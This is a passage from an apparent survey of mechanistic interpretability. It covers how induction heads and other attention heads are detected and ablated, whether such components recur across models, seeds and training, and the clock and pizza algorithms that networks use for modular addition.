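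One solution is to express a head's matrices in terms of tokens. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the one that turns the final vector into scores. Then W_U W_OV W_E gives the direct effect of attending to each token on every token's score, and any rotation of the stream cancels out. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries. It also leaves out whatever earlier layers have added to the stream, which matters more the deeper the head is. The other solution is to use quantities that a rotation can't change, such as eigenvalues, norms and angles.

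### Three scores from the weights

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector that it does not turn. If W_U W_OV W_E has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises its own scores when the head attends to it, which is roughly what copying means. Olsson and colleagues summarise the eigenvalues λᵢ as

copying score = Σᵢ λᵢ / Σᵢ |λᵢ|

The score is 1 if the eigenvalues are all positive, −1 if they are all negative, and about 0 for a random matrix. Calculating it takes less computation than the size of the matrix suggests, because a head of width 64 gives at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and these are also the eigenvalues of the 64 by 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O.

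A high copying score alone is weak evidence that a head is an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying, and a one-layer model has no induction heads. Matching is what distinguishes induction heads, so Elhage and colleagues also look at the eigenvalues of W_Eᵀ S P W_E, the term that compares the current token with the one before position j. Positive eigenvalues mean that the head prefers positions where those two tokens are the same. In their two-layer model, every induction head scored near the top on both measures.

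To find which earlier head supplies the marks, Elhage and colleagues use the K-composition score:

‖S P‖ / (‖S‖ ‖P‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the induction head reads from the directions in which the earlier head writes. The score serves as a wire does in a netlist, but all heads share one stream, so connections vary in strength and the team subtracts the score expected for random matrices.

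The first published diagram of these scores was wrong because the team had reordered the matrices in the product to save time, which changes the norm but not the eigenvalues. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in this small model the circuit includes more than the standard two heads.

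The K-composition score also depends on how strongly a head writes in each direction. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a score that ignores strength. They take the set of directions in which the first head can write and the set from which the second head's keys can read. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those two, and so on up to the head's width m. The projection kernel is

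PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₘ

It runs from 0, when the sets are perpendicular, to m, when they are the same. Suppose each head uses two directions out of a possible three, and the sets have exactly one direction in common:

| First head writes | Second head reads | K-composition score | PK |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ with strength 10, d₂ with strength 1 | d₁ and d₃ equally | 0.70 | 1 |
| d₁ with strength 10, d₂ with strength 1 | d₂ and d₃ equally | 0.07 | 1 |
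| d₁ and d₂ equally | d₁ and d₃ equally | 0.50 | 1 |

In a two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found a high PK only between the two strongest previous-token heads and the top induction head. The K-composition score stood out for just one of those pairs and was fairly high for many others. In GPT-2 small, PK is also high between known previous-token heads and induction heads. But another head, which the team calls an identity head, has a high PK with many later heads, so a high PK alone doesn't indicate an induction circuit.

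The two scores have a rank correlation of 0.84 across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but −0.11 among pairs in the top 3% on either score. Part of that drop comes from selecting pairs for having a high score, but the choice of score still largely determines which pairs an analyst looks at first. The kernel seems better for finding previous-token heads, but it treats weak connections like strong ones, and a weak connection may have no effect on what the model does.

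### A false positive and a false negative

Imagine a model with only two tokens, A and B, and a head with the following matrix W_U W_OV W_E:

| | Head attends to A | Head attends to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the score of A | −1 | −2 |
| Change in the score of B | +3 | +4 |

The eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 2 = 0, so they are 1 and 2, and the copying score is 3/3 = 1, the maximum. But the head does not copy, because it promotes B whatever it attends to. Even when it attends to A, it lowers the score of A and raises the score of B.

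Elhage and colleagues warn that such matrices are possible, although in practice the score agreed with what they found by inspecting the heads. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here −1 + 4, so a high score means only that tokens raise their own scores on average. The score is like a signature in Boolean matching, which two different functions can share. Testing the head's effect on each token separately would expose the mistake.

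The false negative comes from GPT-2, where Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second way to build an induction head. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the stream, so heads can copy positions as well as tokens. On A B C A B, it works as follows:

1. At position 5, an earlier head attends to position 2, where B last occurred, and copies the code for "position 2" into the current vector.
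2. The induction head's query turns this into the code for "position 3". If the model encodes position n as a point on a circle at angle nθ, this is just a rotation by θ, which a matrix can carry out.
3. The head attends to position 3 and copies C.

This version does not need a previous-token head, and nothing marks position 3 as preceded by B. A search for K-composition with a previous-token head would therefore miss it. The random-token test detects it because attention goes to the same position as before. The multiplexer posed the same problem, since its AND-OR and XOR versions compute the same function with different gates.

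The behavioural test can also miss heads. Olsson and colleagues accidentally left the start token out of their copying test, and they note that without it, some heads that matched prefixes in real text got unusually low scores on random sequences. Induction heads attend to the start token when they find no match, so removing it changes how they behave. A test on random tokens is also a poor way to find heads that need real words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes such heads, which copy whole words instead of single tokens.

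### Ablation

A head that passes these tests can perform induction, but the model may not rely on it. Researchers check whether it does by ablating the head. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from the earlier text. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this gain. The team did not ablate heads in its large models, and it regards the evidence for small models with MLPs as only suggestive.

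The result of an ablation can depend on whether later heads' attention patterns are allowed to change. Olsson and colleagues mostly used an ablation that sets a head's output to zero but keeps every later head's original attention pattern. This is a reasonable way to test an induction head, which affects the prediction through what it copies. It would miss most of the effect of a previous-token head, whose main contribution is to change where the induction head attends. When Fittschen and colleagues zeroed both previous-token heads and let the attention patterns change, the induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

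They also tested the first layer, and there the choice of replacement changes the conclusion:

| Change to the first layer | Previous-token head's score | Induction head's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MLP output set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MLP output set to its average | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Attention output set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The third row shows that both heads need only the MLP's constant. The second row alone might suggest that they need something complicated from the MLP.

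When a head is removed from a transformer, another part can make up for the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of tokens the model was about to repeat, and found that a similar head in the next layer often took over when this one was removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that such compensation is common but imperfect, and that normalisation alone may account for about 30% of it. Removing a head changes the size of the vector, and the model then rescales what is left. Gates in a netlist don't adjust in this way, although a chip can have deliberately redundant parts.

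Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. Fittschen and colleagues tested whether it is also sufficient by transplanting it. They copied parts of their English-trained model into a model with random weights, gave the new model its own input and output matrices, and trained it on 30 million words. Copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads gave 79% of the benefit of copying the whole model. Using six random heads in place of those six gave 37%, and copying the first layer alone gave 14%.

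The team then wrote the circuit by hand, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. Before training, the four handwritten induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on random tokens. After training, the model did as well as one that had started with all the original weights. This is strong evidence that the description of the mechanism is right, at least for one small model and short, exact repeats.

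A head that fits the description of an induction head may also do things the description leaves out. *Causal scrubbing*, a method that Barez and colleagues describe, tests an explanation by replacing activations inside a model with activations from other texts that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. If the explanation is complete, the model should predict as well as before. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that, in a two-layer model, the simple account with one previous-token head explained only 35% of the loss (the measure of prediction error), while a more general account explained 89%. An analyst therefore has to decide how much of a head's behaviour the library entry must explain before the head counts as a match, whereas a solver gives a yes-or-no answer about a subcircuit.

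## Whether the same components recur across networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that separately trained networks develop the same parts, which is known as the universality hypothesis. They had found that four image classifiers with different architectures all had neurons that respond to curves, and others that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth areas on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two neurons can be strongly correlated without computing the same thing. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same images.

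If the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table" of features and look up the parts of each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time and start again whenever a new model replaced an old one.

Universality can mean several things. The weakest version is that the same kinds of component recur, so that nearly every transformer has an induction head somewhere. This is enough for functional matching, because a program can test every head. A stronger version is that each kind also recurs in the same layer, which would tell an analyst where to look first. It can't specify a position within the layer, because the numbering of heads there is arbitrary. The strongest version is that the weights themselves recur, so that an analyst could store one head's matrices and search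 other models for copies.

Components can't literally recur as identical weights, since nothing makes separately trained models share coordinates. Different weights can also do the same job, as in the handwritten induction heads of Fittschen and colleagues. Most studies therefore compare behaviour, such as which tokens a head attends to or when a neuron is active.

### The catalogue so far

These are the best-known kinds of attention head besides the induction head:

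| Kind of head | What it does | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attends to the preceding token | Average attention to that position |
| Duplicate-token | Attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token | Attention to that occurrence in text with repeats |
| Successor | Raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" | Whether the OV matrix favours the next item |
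| Copy-suppression | Lowers the score of a token the model was about to repeat | Whether attending to a token lowers its own score |
| Retrieval | Copies information from far back in a long text | Attention to a planted sentence while the model repeats it |
| Function-vector | Carries information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate | Whether its output restores correct answers when the examples are scrambled |
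| First-token | Attends mostly to the first token and contributes little | Attention to the first position |

The test for function-vector heads is the most elaborate. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) take a task such as naming a country's capital and average a head's output over prompts that each contain ten correct examples. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the score of the correct answer rises, the head carries information about the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some of these heads attend to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but fail the induction test on random tokens.

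First-token heads exist because attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes attention to the first token as approximately a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing. It cites a measurement that almost 80% of all attention in Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, goes to the first token.

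The same head can pass the tests for several kinds, because some tests measure where a head attends and others measure what it writes. Researchers also keep proposing new kinds. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), for example, argues for a kind of head that checks whether a token has appeared before without predicting what comes next, which is close to a duplicate-token head.

Even within a single model, a head's label can depend on the test used. *Interpretability in the Wild* labelled three previous-token heads and four induction heads in GPT-2 small. When Yamagiwa and colleagues rescored the model's heads, they kept all three previous-token labels but only two of the induction labels. An apparent difference between two models may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

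### How much of a network the catalogue covers

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, attended while it read 100 passages from novels. About 60% of the attention went to "sinks", mainly the first token and a few other positions that heads use when they have nothing to contribute. Oskin sorted the remaining attention into twelve operations, combined here into fewer rows:

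| Where the attention went | Share, without sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 64 tokens back | 37.2% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| The token that induction would pick | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotes or brackets | 5.8% |
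| None of the twelve: function words at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |

The twelve operations cover 82.7% of this attention, but most of them describe only a location. Similarly, labelling every gate on a chip with its position on the silicon would cover the whole chip but reveal little about what it computes. The heads are also hard to classify, because the largest operation accounted for only 23% of the median head's attention outside the sinks. Oskin rated one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

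In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) classified attention heads in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including two from Pythia, a family of open models made for research. Xu counted a head as one of six kinds if it gave the relevant position at least 30 times the average attention it gave other positions. Xu concluded that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the size of the model.

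That range comes mostly from the method. Xu ranked the heads by how much their outputs varied with the text over the course of training, then classified only the top 30 of 144 or the top 80 of 384. Both cut-offs are just under 21% of the heads, so the result could not have been higher than that. If every head is eligible, at least 70% of the heads in the larger models count as first-token heads. The catalogue covers less than a fifth of the heads or most of them, depending largely on whether first-token heads, which do nothing, are counted as having a function.

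### Models of different sizes

The best early evidence for recurrence across sizes comes from Olsson and colleagues, who trained 34 transformers once each, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This difference was roughly the same at every size.

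One-layer models showed neither change, as expected if the improvement needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. To test this, the team let each head mix the key of the current position with the key of the preceding one:

new kⱼ = σ kⱼ + (1 − σ) kⱼ₋₁

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change makes a previous-token head unnecessary. With it, the one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training.

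Olsson and colleagues distinguish this kind of evidence from correlation. Their ablations covered only small models. In large models they could show only that induction heads and the improvement appeared together, sometimes from as few as 15 snapshots of the training run. Something else that formed at the same time could have caused both, such as a more general ability to combine heads in different layers.

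*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later tested larger models by removing a small share of the induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, which brought it close to random guessing.

Yin and Steinhardt compared 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They labelled the top 2% of heads in each model as induction heads, so every model has some by definition, but induction scores were also similar across sizes. Function-vector scores varied more and were very low in Pythia-70M and Llama 2. Many of the heads whose removal did the most damage scored highly on both measures. The importance of induction heads for learning from examples differed across sizes. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing them while leaving the top function-vector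 heads in place hurt this ability about as little as removing random heads.

Xu reports that a group of three to six heads is necessary for induction in every model tested. The result is clear in the 124-million-parameter model, where removing six heads reduced accuracy on a synthetic test from 16.1% to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% after removing random heads from the same layers. Three of the six were previous-token heads. The result is weaker in the three largest models, which got only 1% to 5% of the 2,000 test sequences right (about 20 to 100) before any heads were removed.

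### The same model trained again

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Changing only the seed is about the smallest change a researcher can make, so a component that doesn't recur across seeds is unlikely to recur across architectures.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens and found the neuron in each of the other four copies whose activity correlated best with it. Because some of the thousands of candidates will match well by chance, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and subtracted the best correlation from this second search. They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5.

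Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Most of the universal neurons had a clear meaning. One is active after a comma, another in medical text, and a third lowers the scores of numbers that could be recent years. The best-matching neurons tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small at three points in training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one point were still universal at the next. But the share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last point, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. They also report that removing all the non-universal neurons barely changed the model's predictions. This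 is hard to believe as stated, because these make up about 94% of the total.

Single neurons are therefore poor library entries. However, functions that many neurons produce together, such as the constant behind the previous-token heads, may recur more often than single neurons do.

For attention heads, the largest comparison is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 kinds of transformer with between two and 12 layers, most of them 50 times each and the 12-layer ones five times. They score a head's stability in three steps:

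1. Run every copy on the same 100 prompts and record each head's attention weights.
2. In each of the other copies, find the head in the same layer whose weights have the highest average cosine similarity with those of the original head.
3. Average these best similarities over the other copies.

In one eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were usually the least stable, and their heads were also the least alike. When heads could be matched across layers, most still matched best at about the same depth, but those in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

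A score of 0.70 overstates how similar two heads are, because attention to the first token inflates it. Suppose two heads each put 80% of their attention on the first token and the other 20% on a single later token, which is different for each head. Their cosine similarity is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, even though they overlap only on the first token, where heads attend when they are inactive. The measure also doesn't compare what the heads copy. Stability fell as the prompts grew longer, and the longest had only 50 tokens, so scores for ordinary documents could be lower.

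Bali and colleagues found that the stability of attention heads depends partly on training. AdamW, an optimiser that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable with almost no effect on prediction error. The residual stream was more stable than the heads under either optimiser. Its stability was measured with a score that ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but the finding suggests that different sets of heads can produce similar information.

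The position of a component can change a lot between seeds. Xu trained an eight-layer model six times to remember a code word and repeat it later. In one run, recall depended mostly on four heads in the first layer, and removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the other five runs, the method for locating such heads picked out ones in the last three layers.

Xu also removed four first-layer heads from one of those five runs, choosing them by their head numbers in the first-layer run, and accuracy fell from 53% to 25%. Xu takes this to mean that both runs use the same first-layer heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, and the random control in that run covered only the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy as much.

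Some components may not form at all. In a common test, a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models the size of GPT-2 small often fail to learn this task in most training runs. Broader patterns seem to recur more reliably. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the heads in four copies of a small model respond to different kinds of token, and found their overall arrangement to be very similar in each copy.

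### The same model at different times

The components of a trained model may have had other functions earlier in training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuit for the sentence-completion task through the training of Pythia models of several sizes. The algorithm stayed the same once it had formed, but individual heads joined or left the circuit, sometimes late in training. Larger models used more components. Gurnee and colleagues would call this algorithmic universality without universality of implementation. It suggests that a library should store the steps of the algorithm and the test for each step, without fixing how many heads carry it out.

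Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training and saw induction heads become function-vector heads, but never the reverse. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose.

One explanation is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complicated function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Another is that these heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt consider the second explanation less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does considerable damage. Either way, an analyst could correctly label a head as an induction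 head at one point in training and a function-vector head later.

Not all heads change like this. Xu examined a 124-million-parameter model whose developers had switched to a different collection of web text late in training. The same five heads passed the induction test before and after the switch. The switch was mild, however, because both collections were English web pages and the second phase was short.

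### Other architectures

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that has no attention heads. It reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Mamba models can still continue repeated sequences, and *Towards Universality* (2024) found that they use a mechanism similar to the transformer's, with slight differences. The main one is that Mamba stores information about each token one position late, so a search for the transformer's exact wiring would fail.

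Other comparisons are less favourable. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) scores Mamba and transformer circuits at 0.78 for similarity of activations but only 0.23 for similarity of function. Olah and colleagues warned about this kind of gap, since two networks that read the same text can have correlated activations without processing it in the same way.

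Smaller design changes can move a component. In multi-head latent attention, a model computes its keys and values from one compressed vector per token, which saves memory. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) tested all 192 heads of a model with this design and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. In most transformers, induction heads are spread over several layers. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient to keep the heads together, but this is a guess based on one model.

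The previous-token heads in that model were in layers 1 to 5. Standard transformers also have previous-token heads before their induction heads, as the two-head mechanism requires. An analyst can rely on this order but not on a layer number, because the layer varies much more. In the three models that Xu classified, the strongest previous-token head is in layer 6 of 12, layer 3 of 12 and layer 5 of 24, counting from 0.

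Circuits with more parts may transfer less well. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for the parts of GPT-2's sentence-completion circuit in three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu reports that different model families rely mainly on different attention patterns for the same task.

### Fixed primitives and simpler networks

Some researchers try to describe a whole network with a fixed set of operations instead of cataloguing heads one at a time. RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, has operations for selecting positions, combining the values there, and applying a function at each position separately. The first two correspond to attention and the last to an MLP. A RASP program for induction has two steps, which correspond to the previous-token head and the induction head.

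Compilers can turn such programs into transformer weights, but the reverse is much harder because a trained head rarely performs just one operation. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted the network during training so that each head read and wrote a few separate variables, then converted the trained network into a readable Python program. Their method works on small tasks, but it doesn't recover a program from a model already trained in the usual way.

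Oskin tried a rougher translation on an ordinary model, turning heads into simple prediction rules and checking how often the rules agreed with Mistral-7B. Rules based on nearby attention added almost nothing to a forecast from word counts. The most useful rule, which came from 16 heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, was to copy whatever followed that occurrence. It applied at only a tenth to a fifth of positions. Methods that chose the occurrence from the text alone gave a little over half the same improvement. The rest depends on how the heads choose between occurrences, which the rule does not explain.

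Researchers can also make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. These models need far more computation to reach a given level of ability, much as a chip would be larger and slower if its designers skipped optimisation to keep the netlist readable. Smaller circuits are easier to compare with a library entry, but two training runs could still produce different small circuits for the same task.

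## Looking for an adder inside a neural network

Chips contain nothing like an induction head, so comparing the two kinds of search is fairer when both look for the same component. An adder is the obvious choice because researchers have reverse-engineered addition in chips, small networks and large language models.

Most of the detailed work on small networks uses modular addition, where you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number n. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2. An 8-bit adder on a chip does the same with n = 256 if it drops its final carry.

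### The clock method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The team then worked out from the weights and activations how it was adding.

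The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds two angles with the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The score of each possible answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

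With n = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The identities give

cos = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

This is the point at 60°, which stands for 2. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

One frequency is not enough for a large n, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With n = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of these frequencies made its predictions clearly worse. Removing every frequency except these five reduced its prediction error by 70%.

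### The pizza method

The clock method has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies what a head copies by a weight that also depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and made the attention weights constant in some of them, so that attention could only add the vectors for a and b. These networks still learned modular addition, using a method the team named "pizza".

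The pizza method averages the two points on the circle. Here are four sums on the 12-hour clock that all equal 2:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 330°, 90° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | none | 0 |

The first three averages lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to find the line without regard to which side of the centre the point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from a typical MLP's nonlinear function. For 8 + 6, the average is at x = −0.75 and y = −0.43. A simple version of the calculation is

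|x| − |y| = 0.32

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.61

These two numbers give a direction of about 63°, and the nearest number on the clock is 2, at 60°.

The last row of the table shows the method's weakness. The numbers 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is at the centre. The average for 9 + 3 is also at the centre, although that sum is 0. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 33% of sums right, compared with 91% with three circles.

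The score of an answer c is now approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the score the clock method gives. The first depends on a − b, the difference between the two numbers, so one of the team's two tests measures how much the correct answer's score depends on that difference, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). A typical pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical clock network 0.85. The other test measures how an output score responds to small changes in each input vector. The pizza method uses only the sum of the two vectors, so changing either one has the same effect, whereas in the clock method the effects usually differ. The average similarity of the two responses was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

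A good fit to one formula is limited evidence that a network computes it, because another formula may fit better. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%. An analyst with only the clock formula in the library might well have accepted it as an approximate match.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the mix of constant and learned attention. One-layer networks switched from pizza to clock as the learned share rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But many networks appeared to use neither method. By a fairly strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had vectors arranged in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In others the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team did not analyse in detail.

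### One family with different members

Even networks that use the same method differ in their frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained their network five times with different random seeds:

| Training run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

None of the 56 possible frequencies appears in more than two of the five runs, so a library entry that stored the main run's frequencies would fail to match the other four.

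In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found the same pattern in a wider set of tasks. They trained networks on group operations, such as modular addition and combining permutations (reorderings of a list). In their account, the network represents each element of the group as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, one for each frequency. Every network's solutions came from the same family, which supports the universality hypothesis, but the particular solutions it learned varied with the random seed, which counts against the hypothesis.

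Later work disputes which family it is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. A coset is a set of elements that are equivalent in some respect, such as all the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

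McCracken and colleagues use a looser version of this idea to unify the clock and the pizza. Suppose n is 91, which is 7 × 13. If a sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, the answer must be 10. A prime n can't be factored this way, but each frequency can still narrow down the answer, because a neuron with that frequency is active only for answers that lie close together on its circle. Combining a few frequencies leaves one answer. The team calls this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after the theorem behind the exact version.

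Their mathematics also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and even odds (ρ = 0.5), the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. The five runs above used three to five frequencies.

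To compare neurons with different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues reorder the input values. A neuron with frequency 14 goes through 14 cycles as a runs from 0 to 112. Reading its activity at 0, 8, 16 and so on, wrapping round at 113, gives a single cycle, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. When n is prime, every frequency has a step that does this. After the reordering, neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs look alike. The reordering serves the same purpose as a canonical form in Boolean matching.

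The team replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy usually stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. In deeper transformers, fitting the later layers also required waves in a + b. Because this test is applied to neurons instead of the input vectors, some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues counted as non-circular might also pass it.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded one trained network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the inputs to the neurons of a single frequency. In both networks the inputs formed a flat disc, the shape you get by averaging pairs of points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. They conclude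 that the clock as described in 2023, with the angles already added when they reach the MLP, "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is good evidence that the two labels exaggerate the difference, although the two 2025 papers share most of their authors and so are not independent. The published clock and pizza networks still gave very different results on Zhong's tests, which measure outputs. Whether to call them one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Chip designers face the same choice with ripple-carry and faster adders, and a library can reasonably have one entry for "adder" with more specific entries below it.

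*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a very different kind of network, an image generator, to add numbers shown as pictures. The generator also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, along with everything else, and researchers have described the result in three ways.

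Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that each represents a number as a point on a helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and the others trace circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-10 circle tracks the last digit, and the period-2 circle tracks whether the number is even. When they moved a model's activations to a different number's place on the helix, the model's answer changed accordingly. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and that those in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn it into an answer.

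They conclude that the models use the clock method. The experiments strongly support the helix, but their support for the clock method is weaker. The main evidence for the clock method is that a helix for a + b appears, but the pizza method also ends with waves in a + b.

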